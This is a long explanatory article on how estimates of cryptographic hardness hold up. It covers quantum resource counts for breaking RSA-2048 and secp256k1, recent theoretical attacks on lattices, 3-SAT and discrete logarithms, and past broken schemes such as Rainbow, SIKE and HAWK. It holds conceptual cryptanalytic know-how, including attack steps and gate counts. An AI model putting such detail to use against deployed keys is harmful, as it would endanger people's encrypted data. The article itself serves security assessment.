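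Finding a discrete logarithm also comes down to finding a period. On the small curve in Section 1, let P be the point (5, 1) and Q the point (3, 1), which is 4P. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes how the quantum computer computes uP + vQ for all pairs of numbers u and v. Because Q is 4P, the result stays the same when u rises by 4 and v falls by 1. The Fourier transform reveals this repeating step and therefore the secret number 4. The same method breaks the original Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

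Quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, explains that elliptic curves resist attacks by ordinary computers better, so people chose 256-bit keys for them instead of 2,048-bit ones, but that the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mostly on key length. Shor's algorithm does not work on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but Eddy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*, reports that the AI model Claude found a different, theoretical quantum attack on both.

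### Grover's search

Nobody has found a hidden period in AES that would reveal its key, so the best general quantum attack on it is a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996. The method starts by giving every possible key the same amplitude. Each step tests all the keys at once, flips the sign of the right key's amplitude, and then reflects every amplitude about their average.

With four keys, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the right key's amplitude makes it −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting about 1/4 turns −1/2 into 1 and each remaining 1/2 into 0, so a measurement after one step always gives the right key. With N keys, each early step adds about 2/√N to the right key's amplitude, so the search takes about √N steps, or 2^64 for a 128-bit key.

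The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, so AES-128 is harder to break with a quantum computer than the 64 bits of security people sometimes attribute to it would suggest. If M quantum computers divide N possible keys among themselves, each still needs about √(N/M) steps, so the search is only √M times faster than on one machine. A million quantum computers can therefore search only a thousand times faster than one, whereas a million ordinary computers can search a million times faster than one. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm that works only by testing keys can do substantially better.

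NIST accounts for this with a limit on circuit depth, the number of gates (basic operations) that an attacker can run in sequence. The lowest limit it suggested was 2^40 gates, roughly what it expected a quantum computer to manage in a year. At that speed, 2^64 steps would take 17 million years if testing a key took only one gate, and it takes far more. Finishing within a year would require about 280 trillion machines. AES is therefore far less vulnerable than RSA or elliptic curves, and AES-256 adds a very large margin.

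### How error correction links the costs

Researchers describe the cost of running Shor's algorithm with four numbers: logical qubits, Toffoli gates, physical qubits and running time.

A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom. Most estimates assume that about one in a thousand operations on physical qubits fails, but breaking a key takes millions or billions of logical gates. Error correction therefore spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical ones. In the best-understood method, the surface code, the physical qubits form a flat grid, and repeated checks between neighbours detect errors without revealing the data. In Gidney and Ekerå's layout, a logical qubit takes up 2(d + 1)^2 physical qubits, where d measures the level of protection, so d = 25 requires 1,352. The chance of an undetected failure shrinks exponentially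 as d rises.

A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Quantum operations have to be reversible, and this gate is a reversible version of the logical AND that arithmetic needs. Error-corrected machines usually perform it with specially prepared "magic states", which take extra qubits and time to produce. The running time is therefore roughly the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the time each one takes, unless the machine can run several at once.

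*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calculates the volume of a run by multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates. Any logical qubit can fail at any step, so the failure rate per qubit per step must be well below one divided by the volume. With 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, that is well below one in 100 billion. An algorithm with fewer gates therefore takes less time and also needs fewer physical qubits to protect each logical qubit.

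### From a billion qubits to under a million

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the 2012 estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key at a billion physical qubits, although the 2012 paper by Austin Fowler and colleagues gave about 220 million. In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. They assumed superconducting qubits connected only to their neighbours, an error rate of 0.1 percent, a round of error checks every microsecond, and a control system that takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. They described their results as ballpark figures with large systematic uncertainties.

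Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept these hardware assumptions and reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Earlier methods had to hold a number as long as the key in quantum memory. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to do the arithmetic modulo many small primes and compute only a small part of the result, which is all that Shor's algorithm needs. But their method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion, with 1,399 logical qubits. The 2019 design used 2.7 billion Toffoli gates and about 6,200 logical qubits. Gidney also stored idle logical qubits more densely and made magic states in less space.

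Estimates from 2026 are much lower, but they assume different hardware. In October the company Iceberg Quantum estimated that 99,000 superconducting qubits with long-range connections could break RSA-2048 in five days. In March the start-up Oratomic published a design based on neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place and move around. Because distant atoms can be brought together, the design can use error-correcting codes that need far fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fits 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 physical ones, not counting the extra qubits needed for checks and computation. Its fastest design would break RSA-2048 in 97 days with about 102,000 atoms.

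The lowest of these recent figures for breaking RSA-2048 within days comes from the French company Alice & Bob. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that 22,593 of the company's "cat qubits" could break it in 3.14 days, in an average of 9.6 runs of just under eight hours each. Qubits are subject to bit flips, which turn 0 into 1 or the reverse, and phase flips, which reverse the relative direction of the amplitudes. Cat qubits can be designed to make bit flips extremely rare, so the machine mainly has to correct phase flips. But the estimate assumes that a cat qubit lasts about 100 years, on average, between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it lasts only about an hour, the machine needs another layer of error correction and about 45,000 qubits.

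### Why estimates for one curve range from minutes to years

In March 2026 Google published a new estimate of the quantum resources needed to break secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, under hardware assumptions similar to Gidney's. The best earlier design needed about 9 million physical qubits.

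Most of the work is adding points on the curve. The algorithm processes u and v 16 bits at a time. For each group of bits, it looks up a precomputed point and adds it to a running total. Two 256-bit numbers would need 32 additions, but a table lookup replaces the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer replaces the last three. Each of the remaining 28 additions takes 2 to 3 million Toffoli gates.

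Babbush and colleagues allow 15 microseconds for each Toffoli gate, so 70 million gates take 18 minutes and 90 million take 23. Half of the algorithm depends only on the curve, so an attacker could run that half before seeing a public key, which would leave 9 or 12 minutes of work. This is the source of the nine minutes mentioned in news reports. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, and an attacker who found the private key before then could redirect the payment. Babbush and colleagues consider Bitcoin mining, which is a search problem, safe from Grover's method.

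Other designs for the same task take much longer, mainly because each gate is slower. Each time per gate in the table, except Google's, is the total time divided by the number of Toffoli gates.

| Design | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time per Toffoli gate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | superconducting | under 500,000 | 15 microseconds | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | cat qubits | 29,588 | 60 microseconds | 1 hour |
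| IonQ | trapped ions | 19,397 | 0.06 seconds | 26 days per attempt |
| Cain and colleagues, fastest | neutral atoms | 26,000 | 0.01 seconds | 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues, balanced | neutral atoms | 11,961 | 0.25 seconds | 264 days |

Oratomic's "10,000 qubits" and "10 days" therefore describe different machines. The smallest design would need three years for a 256-bit curve and 120 years for RSA-2048, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. The estimates for both Oratomic designs in the table use Google's gate count, but assume that a round of error checks takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond. The fastest design recovers some of the lost time by running up to 130 gates in parallel.

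The IonQ estimate comes from *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026), and *IonQ Compiles Shor’s Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026) gives the exact number of ions. The attack uses 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates, and each attempt has an estimated 86 percent chance of success. In November, Guang and colleagues showed how to replace this attack with 102 shorter runs, each using 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. Each run has about a quarter of the volume of an IonQ attempt, so a machine with a higher logical error rate could complete it, but the total work is almost nine times that of three IonQ attempts.

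### Google's hidden circuits

Google did not publish the circuits behind its March estimate. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that defenders need to know what resources an attack would require, but that publishing the details might help criminals. Publishing the estimate without support could also have damaged confidence in cryptocurrencies, so Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why.

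Google claimed to have a circuit of a certain size that adds points on the curve correctly for most inputs. The circuit does only reversible arithmetic, so an ordinary computer can simulate it on one input at a time. Google wrote a program that runs the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. The inputs come from a hash of the circuit, which makes it hard to choose inputs that a faulty circuit would pass. A cryptographic tool then produced a short proof that the program had run and the circuit had passed. The proof covers only the logical circuit for adding points, so the number of physical qubits still depends on Google's assumptions about hardware.

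The proof's software had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm produced a valid-looking proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. One bug allowed gates to run without being counted. Another let a circuit erase a qubit, which a real quantum circuit can do only by measuring it. Google fixed the code, and the bugs do not affect its scientific claims.

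The circuits stayed secret for only two months. On 1 June Schrottenloher published a design with about 1.5 percent more qubits and slightly fewer Toffoli gates, along with the code to build and test it. Google's logical estimate therefore no longer depends on trusting the proof. A public contest has since reduced both counts further. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports a circuit that uses 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates per addition, compared with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million in Google's smaller version.

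Craig Gidney, who worked on Google's circuits, now thinks that secrecy was the wrong approach and that "We should just publish openly." In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that Schrottenloher had worked out the main ideas from Google's earlier papers. He also argues that announcing a secret solution attracts more people to the problem, assures them that a solution exists, and lets criminals know whom to threaten.

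### How close are the machines?

No existing quantum computer comes close to these requirements. Physics World reported in 2026 that Google's most advanced processor, Willow, had 105 physical qubits, so the attack on secp256k1 would need almost 5,000 times as many. Researchers have trapped 6,100 neutral atoms in one array but have not used it to compute. Cain and colleagues report error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, but each round of error checks took several milliseconds, while their design assumes one millisecond. IonQ launched its latest platform, Superion 256, on the same day it published its estimate for 19,397 ions.

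The number of qubits is also a poor guide to how soon an attack will be possible. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that Oratomic's smallest design mostly combines techniques that laboratories have demonstrated separately, while its fastest one depends on more speculative advances. Babbush and colleagues think that half a million qubits on a flat grid may be easier to build than 100,000 with complicated long-range connections. They also warn against expecting steady progress, because the field advances by overcoming particular barriers to building larger machines. Overcoming one of them could close the gap quickly.

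Forecasts of when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist vary. In June 2026, Gidney put the chance of one within years above 10 percent but not above 50 percent. According to Ivezic's *Aaronson Warns* (2026), Scott Aaronson said that hardware experts expect one by around 2029. Pappalardo and colleagues, who work for or with a company building such hardware, expect tests on RSA-2048 to become practical only "in a few years". These individual judgements rest mainly on predictions of how fast hardware will improve, which are much harder to check than a gate count. Gidney argues that even a 10 percent chance justifies action by people responsible for security. An attacker can also record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

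## When does a faster algorithm in theory threaten keys in use?

Shor's algorithm threatens real keys because it is already far faster than ordinary methods at 256 or 2,048 bits. Many other theoretical speed-ups only help at input sizes nobody will ever use. Suppose one algorithm takes n² steps on an input of length n, and another takes 10^30 × n steps. The second is faster in the limit, but it takes fewer steps only when n exceeds 10^30, the crossover point. Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if its crossover point is larger than any input that could occur in practice.

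Theorists usually state running times in a notation that hides constant factors. O(n) means "at most some constant times n", and the constant could be 2 or 10^30. The constant matters even more in an exponent, as in 2^O(n), because changing 2^n to 2^(3n) cubes the running time. In the autumn of 2026, AI models found faster algorithms for several problems in or near cryptography, and other researchers worked out how large the hidden constants were.

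### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", with at most three conditions each. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments takes 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. Even with δ = 0.001, this minimum would double with every thousand extra variables.

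In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations within hours of each other, both with computer-checked proofs. Their algorithms count the satisfying assignments in 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps. This exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows, so no fixed δ can be right. The running time still grows much faster than any polynomial, so the result does not settle whether P equals NP.

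Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one of OpenAI's two methods with three variables and the clauses "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses. Because the clauses share y, one cannot count the solutions to each separately and multiply. The method replaces y in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is an adjustable number, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only z, so the problem splits into two parts with three solutions and one, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so the count at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

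In a large formula the line becomes a curve, and the method needs several values of T and several rates of change at each. These take a lot of computation, so the saving grows very slowly. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, OpenAI's stronger bound is 2^(Cn/√ln n), where C is the hidden constant. This is smaller than 2^n only when n is greater than e^(C²), which is about 8,100 variables if C = 3 and about 10^43 if C = 10. Dias and Lima worked out C from the proof for one standard family of random formulas and got about 600,000.

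In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider asked at what input size OpenAI's algorithms stop trying every assignment. The algorithm that achieves the main bound still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm has a lower crossover point, but it is not low enough to be practical. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables and combines them recursively. Each level of recursion lowers the exponent by a constant factor but squares the number of tables, so ten levels starting from two tables need 2^1,024 tables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated when the algorithm would overtake the best known ones, which are faster than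 exhaustive search, and then improved Anthropic's algorithm.

| Algorithm | Type of formula | No proven gain below | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | any | 2^(10^10) variables | Szeider |
| OpenAI, appendix | any | 2^131,071 variables and clauses | Szeider |
| OpenAI, appendix | few clauses per variable | 2^(10^9) variables and clauses in total | Dias and Lima |
| Anthropic, original | one clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses | Majdoddin |
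| Anthropic, improved | one clause per variable | 2^420 clauses | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic, improved | any | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables | Majdoddin |

The two figures for OpenAI's appendix differ because Szeider's is the size above which the algorithm does something other than exhaustive search, while Dias and Lima's much larger figure is the size at which the proof first guarantees that the algorithm is faster.

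Ciphers are even further from danger than the table suggests. An attacker can write the search for an AES-128 key as a 3-SAT formula with one variable for each gate's output. Testing a key takes about 2^15 gates, so the formula has about 33,000 variables. The new bound depends on the total number of variables, so it would give about 2^10,000 steps even if the hidden constant were 1. Ordinary key search needs only 2^128 trials because the 128 key bits determine all the other variables.

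### Anthropic's attack on module lattices

An internal research version of Claude found the theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA mentioned in the last section, and Anthropic published it on 30 November 2026. The attack solves problems on module lattices, the structured lattices that both schemes use, by exploiting the pattern in their equations.

ML-KEM-512 (formerly Kyber-512) uses a 512 × 512 table of coefficients made of four 256 × 256 blocks. The block size, 256, is the degree n, and the number of blocks along each side, two, is the rank k. Within a block, each column after the first is the previous column shifted down one place, with the bottom number moved to the top and its sign reversed. The first columns of the four blocks, 1,024 numbers in total, therefore determine all 262,144 coefficients.

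Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks on lattice schemes do not use this pattern. The number of steps they take grows exponentially with n. For a fixed rank, Anthropic's algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, which is called quasi-polynomial because it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

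Naively substituting n = 256 into n^(log n) gives 256^8, or 2^64, because the base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8. That is far less than the 2^137 gates in Matzov's disputed estimate for the best earlier attack on Kyber-512.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, received the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k)·log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. It estimates that an attack on ML-KEM-512 would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker.

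The way a scheme grows with k matters a lot because a polynomial in k can easily raise the exponent enough to turn 2^64 into 2^1000. The exponent has to grow by a factor of almost 16. If poly(k) were k^4, for example, it would be 16 at k = 2, and the exponent would be 64 × 16 = 1,024.

| Degree n | Rank k | Illustrative cost, n^(k^4·log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 (ML-KEM-512) | 2^1,024 |
| 256 | 3 (ML-KEM-768) | 2^5,184 |
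| 256 | 4 (ML-KEM-1024) | 2^16,384 |
| 512 | 2 | 2^1,296 |

The algorithm scales well when n grows and k stays the same. Doubling n in the last row raises the exponent by only about a quarter, but would roughly double it for the older attacks. ML-KEM's designers instead kept n at 256 and added components, so that the same code for multiplying blocks works at every security level. Each added component also makes the new attack much harder.

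Not every lattice scheme has this protection. FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST selected alongside ML-DSA, has degree 512 or 1,024 and raises the degree to increase security. Ryan counts it among the schemes whose key strengths need reassessment, although the attack does not break it either.

For schemes of rank 2, suppose the new attack took only 2^1000 operations at n = 256 and its exponent grew with the square of log n. Suppose also that the older attack's exponent was 137 at n = 256 and grew in proportion to n. The new attack would then overtake the older one a little above n = 4,000, where both would take more than 2^2,000 operations, far too many to carry out. The new attack therefore cannot break keys of any size unless someone improves it.

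### What the companion papers imply for unstructured lattices

Anthropic released three other papers with the attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that their results support the security of lattice cryptography. CIRG explains that the results strengthen the theoretical foundation for unstructured lattices, whose coefficients follow no pattern. Anthropic also found no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considers the lack of better attacks meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure.

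A faster algorithm can also fail to threaten keys in use because it needs more input than attackers know how to produce, whatever its constants. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), from the same autumn, solves a problem closely related to LWE, using a method found mainly by ChatGPT-5.6 Sol. The algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of specially prepared quantum states, each carrying a little information about the secret, but the known conversion from LWE produces only a polynomial number. A faster quantum computer would not help, because an attack on LWE would need either an algorithm that uses fewer states or a conversion that produces more.

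Some earlier quantum algorithms also exploit lattice structure. Those for ideal lattices, which are module lattices of rank 1, find fairly short vectors, but these can be longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows almost exponentially. *Beyond LWE* (2026) concludes that at this level of accuracy the algorithms matter for the theoretical foundations of structured lattices but not for their concrete security.

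### Subexponential discrete logarithms

The refutation of ETH also led to new algorithms for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm. Pollard's method takes about 2^(b/2) steps on a b-bit curve, or 2^128 for P-256. At the end of October, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, published an algorithm for curves over prime fields, such as P-256. Its expected running time is 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), according to kjfriedo in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

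At b = 256, the base-2 logarithm of b is 8, and its fourth root is about 1.68. With a hidden constant of 1, the algorithm would take about 2^152 steps, more than Pollard's method. It would be faster only when the fourth root of log b exceeded 2, for curves of more than 65,536 bits. With a constant of 2, that threshold rises to 2^256 bits. The constant would have to be below about 0.84 for the algorithm to be faster at 256 bits, which is unlikely for a method built on the ETH algorithms.

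Subexponential algorithms differ widely in how fast their running times grow. For the number field sieve, which is also subexponential, doubling an RSA key from 7,680 to 15,360 bits increases the exponent of the running time by only a third, from 192 to 256. In the Bochum formula, doubling the size of a curve from 256 to 512 bits increases the exponent by 94 percent, almost as much as for an exponential attack.

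On 24 November Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren posted *A Deterministic Subexponential-time Algorithm for the Discrete Logarithm Problem*, whose algorithm needs no random choices. That matters to theorists but hardly to attackers, who can easily generate random numbers. After social media posts claimed that the result broke elliptic-curve signatures, Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, applied the procedure to P-256. One step, an exhaustive search over combinations, takes far more work than Pollard's whole attack. Kanno found no reason to change the estimate of 128 bits, but did not rule out a faster way to do the counting.

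Neither preprint gives a concrete estimate of the computation needed to break P-256, so they cannot by themselves explain the US government's December warning about 256-bit curves. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) found no public paper that does.

The mathematician Claus Diem presented an older result of this kind under the title *An interesting result without any cryptological implications*. It concerns curves over fields with q^n elements, where each element consists of n elements of a smaller field of size q. If log q is at least slightly more than 2n², computing a discrete logarithm takes time polynomial in q. When log q is a fixed multiple of n², the length N of a field element in bits is proportional to n³, and the time is 2^O(n²), or 2^O(N^(2/3)). This is a much larger saving than in the Bochum formula, but it applies to a special sequence of fields and not to the prime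 fields of standard curves such as P-256.

### Secure in the limit but weak at the real size

A scheme can be secure in the limit and still easy to break at its real key size (Section 2). Attacks can also get much faster without affecting an asymptotic security claim. If the best attack on a cipher improved from 2^λ steps to 2^(λ−60), it would still be exponential, but finding a 128-bit key would take only 2^68 steps, or $256 at Section 4's price for custom chips. Cryptanalysts spend much of their time looking for speedups like this, and AI models have started to find better attacks on particular schemes, such as the key-recovery attack on HAWK signatures that Anthropic developed with its model Mythos Preview.

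A key size can also be weak for reasons that don't affect nearby sizes. In *Solving Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm Problems Using Weil Descent*, Jacobson, Menezes and Stein (2001) studied a curve over a field with 2^155 elements that resisted all previously known attacks. Pollard's method would have taken around 2^77 steps, but they solved the problem with modest computing resources. Because 155 is 5 × 31, the field contains smaller fields. A technique called Weil descent uses one of these to convert the problem into one on a more complicated curve, where an attacker can collect relations and combine them, much as in factoring. If 155 were prime, there would have been no useful smaller field for this conversion. Nobody could have found this weakness from a claim about how hard the problem becomes as fields grow.

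### Should an asymptotic attack lower confidence?

An asymptotically faster attack should change the estimate of how much computation it takes to break a key today only if it needs less than the known attacks at that key's size. None of the algorithms from the autumn of 2026 meets this condition. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts the running time of the lattice attack at longer than the life of the galaxy. If the attack takes more than 2^1000 operations, it would run for far longer than that.

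The harder question is whether someone will find a practical version while the keys still protect something valuable. Before the lattice paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that hidden constants "can be and very often are improved". For the ETH algorithms, Majdoddin reduced the exponent of one crossover point from 33,858 to 420 within days of Anthropic's publication. Lattice sieving improved too. It began in 2001 as a theoretical result, and for years enumeration worked better in practice despite being asymptotically slower. Cryptographers now base their estimates for ML-KEM on sieving.

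But improving constants may not be enough. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's recursion can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants. This limit helps explain why the gap is so large, although it doesn't apply to OpenAI's algorithm and a different idea could get around it. Nobody has published a similar limit for the lattice attack. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but leaves open whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

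The lattice result is a stronger reason for doubt than the refutation of ETH because it exploits the structure that ML-KEM relies on for efficiency, which designers had assumed gave attackers little help. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run, though it still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Aaronson asks why standards bodies did not accept the larger keys of unstructured lattices. The usual answer is efficiency, but that argument is weaker for small amounts of data that must stay secret for decades, where larger keys add little overhead.

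After reading the paper, Aaronson added that its effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank (update quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). The arithmetic supports this. If someone reduced the exponent to k·(log n)², with no other hidden factor, an attack would take 2^128 quantum operations on ML-KEM-512 and 2^256 on ML-KEM-1024. The ML-KEM-512 figure would be below current gate estimates for attacks with ordinary computers, although each quantum operation would require far more resources.

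## How reliable are estimates that a problem is hard?

A rating of 128 bits means that the most efficient published attack takes about 2^128 operations. Unless the analysis contains an error, breaking the key can't take more work than that, but it could take far less, because nobody has proved a useful lower bound for any of the problems in Section 1. The evidence for the rating is that people have looked for a more efficient attack and failed, so the strength of that evidence depends on how well they looked.

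### How past estimates failed

In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to Scientific American readers with a message encrypted under a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. Gardner reported Ronald Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 about 600 volunteers using some 1,600 computers finished factoring RSA-129 after less than a year.

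The error came mostly from the choice of algorithm. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's 1978 paper on RSA used a faster factoring method by Richard Schroeppel. By that method's formula, factoring RSA-129 takes about 6 × 10^17 operations, or 19,000 years at one operation per microsecond. The volunteers used a descendant of the method and did about 5,000 years of work at one instruction per microsecond. An operation isn't quite the same as an instruction, but the formula was roughly right, while the magazine's figure was too high by a factor of trillions.

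A security estimate in bits can be based on an attack that is not the fastest one. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) recovered the key of a challenge labelled TII-252 in about six minutes on a laptop, using an attack that came out of experiments with AI. The label meant a crude search would take 2^252 steps. The challenge uses a small version of the McEliece encryption scheme with unusual parameters, and the attack does not work on the version ISO standardized.

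Two candidates in NIST's post-quantum competition failed much more suddenly in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, used a system of quadratic equations as its public key. The equations had a hidden layered structure that made them easy for the key's owner to solve. In February 2022 Ward Beullens used this structure to recover keys of the smallest size in the second-round submission in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

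SIKE, a key-exchange scheme based on a design from 2011, was broken in July 2022. Each user kept secret a map between two elliptic curves but published where it sent certain points, so that both users could compute the same key. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used this published information and a theorem from 1997 to recover a key of the smallest size in about an hour on one processor core.

The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE did not break the simpler problems underneath them. Rainbow had added layers to an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV). NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists UOV among the signature schemes that advanced in a later competition. It also lists SQIsign, which uses maps between curves as SIKE did but does not publish SIKE's extra points. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports a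 similar pattern from a search by AI agents for flaws in published schemes. Eight constructions failed, each because of something the designers had built on top of the hard problem.

Attacks on AES have improved little since 2000. By then cryptanalysts could attack seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, and seven is still the limit for attacks that beat exhaustive search by more than a few bits. The best attack on the full cipher, from 2011, takes about 2^126 steps, compared with 2^128 for exhaustive search.

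Age explains only part of the difference, since Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken. Structure explains more of it, because the structure that gives a public-key scheme its trapdoor may also help an attacker, whereas the designer of a cipher or hash function can try to remove all structure. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) gives the example of the hash function BLAKE3, a long sequence of XORs, additions and bit rotations with no simpler description.

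An estimate is also more reliable when the problem has been studied extensively against the relevant kind of attack. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, a 2024 post on Bruce Schneier's blog, pointed out that decades of failed attacks on lattices with ordinary computers are weak evidence of resistance to quantum attacks, which had received much less attention. The theoretical attack on module lattices that Anthropic published in November 2026 was a quantum attack.

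There had also been some warning before Rainbow and SIKE were broken. Beullens lowered the security estimates for Rainbow in 2020, and from 2017 researchers used the scheme's extra points to attack unusual variants of SIKE. There were similar warnings before the next scheme was broken.

### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a lattice signature scheme from 2022. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced it to the third round of the later competition, where it was the only lattice scheme among nine candidates. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack, found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that roughly halved HAWK's strength.

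HAWK's secret key is a basis, a set of short vectors that generates a lattice shaped like a square grid. The public key records the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them. Anyone who finds a basis with the same lengths and angles can forge signatures. The vectors' entries are polynomials in a symbol ζ, where ζ^n = −1. The degree n is 512 or 1,024 in the versions meant for use, and 256 in a weaker version that the designers offered as a target for attacks.

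Straznickas and Weis describe a three-step attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The attack replaces ζ with −ζ, so 3 + 2ζ + 5ζ² becomes 3 − 2ζ + 5ζ². This swap preserves sums and products, so any equation about the key remains true after it. Previous attacks of this type used only complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ.

1. Write the secret basis as a matrix B, and let B′ be the result of the swap. The attacker knows neither, but the matrix V = B⁻¹B′ satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The solutions form a lattice with n dimensions, half as many as HAWK's own lattice, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
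2. Find the shortest vectors. Because the new lattice is almost a square grid, the attacker only has to solve shortest-vector problems in dimension n/2 + 1. For HAWK-512 that is 257, while the designers had expected an attacker to need dimension 452.
3. Use V to construct a symmetry of HAWK's own lattice, and use the symmetry to compute a basis that signs as well as the original.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already published the last step, proving that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of this kind could halve HAWK's bits of security. They knew of none that would work, and they presented their paper as support for HAWK's security assumption. HAWK's designers had recently amended that assumption because another team had found a symmetry that broke its first version.

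Finding a HAWK-512 key was thought to take 2^150 gates, but a new attack needs at most 2^108. For HAWK-1024, the estimate was 2^288, and the new upper limit is 2^182. A less cautious calculation in the same paper gives 2^81 for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024. All of these gate counts are still out of reach in practice.

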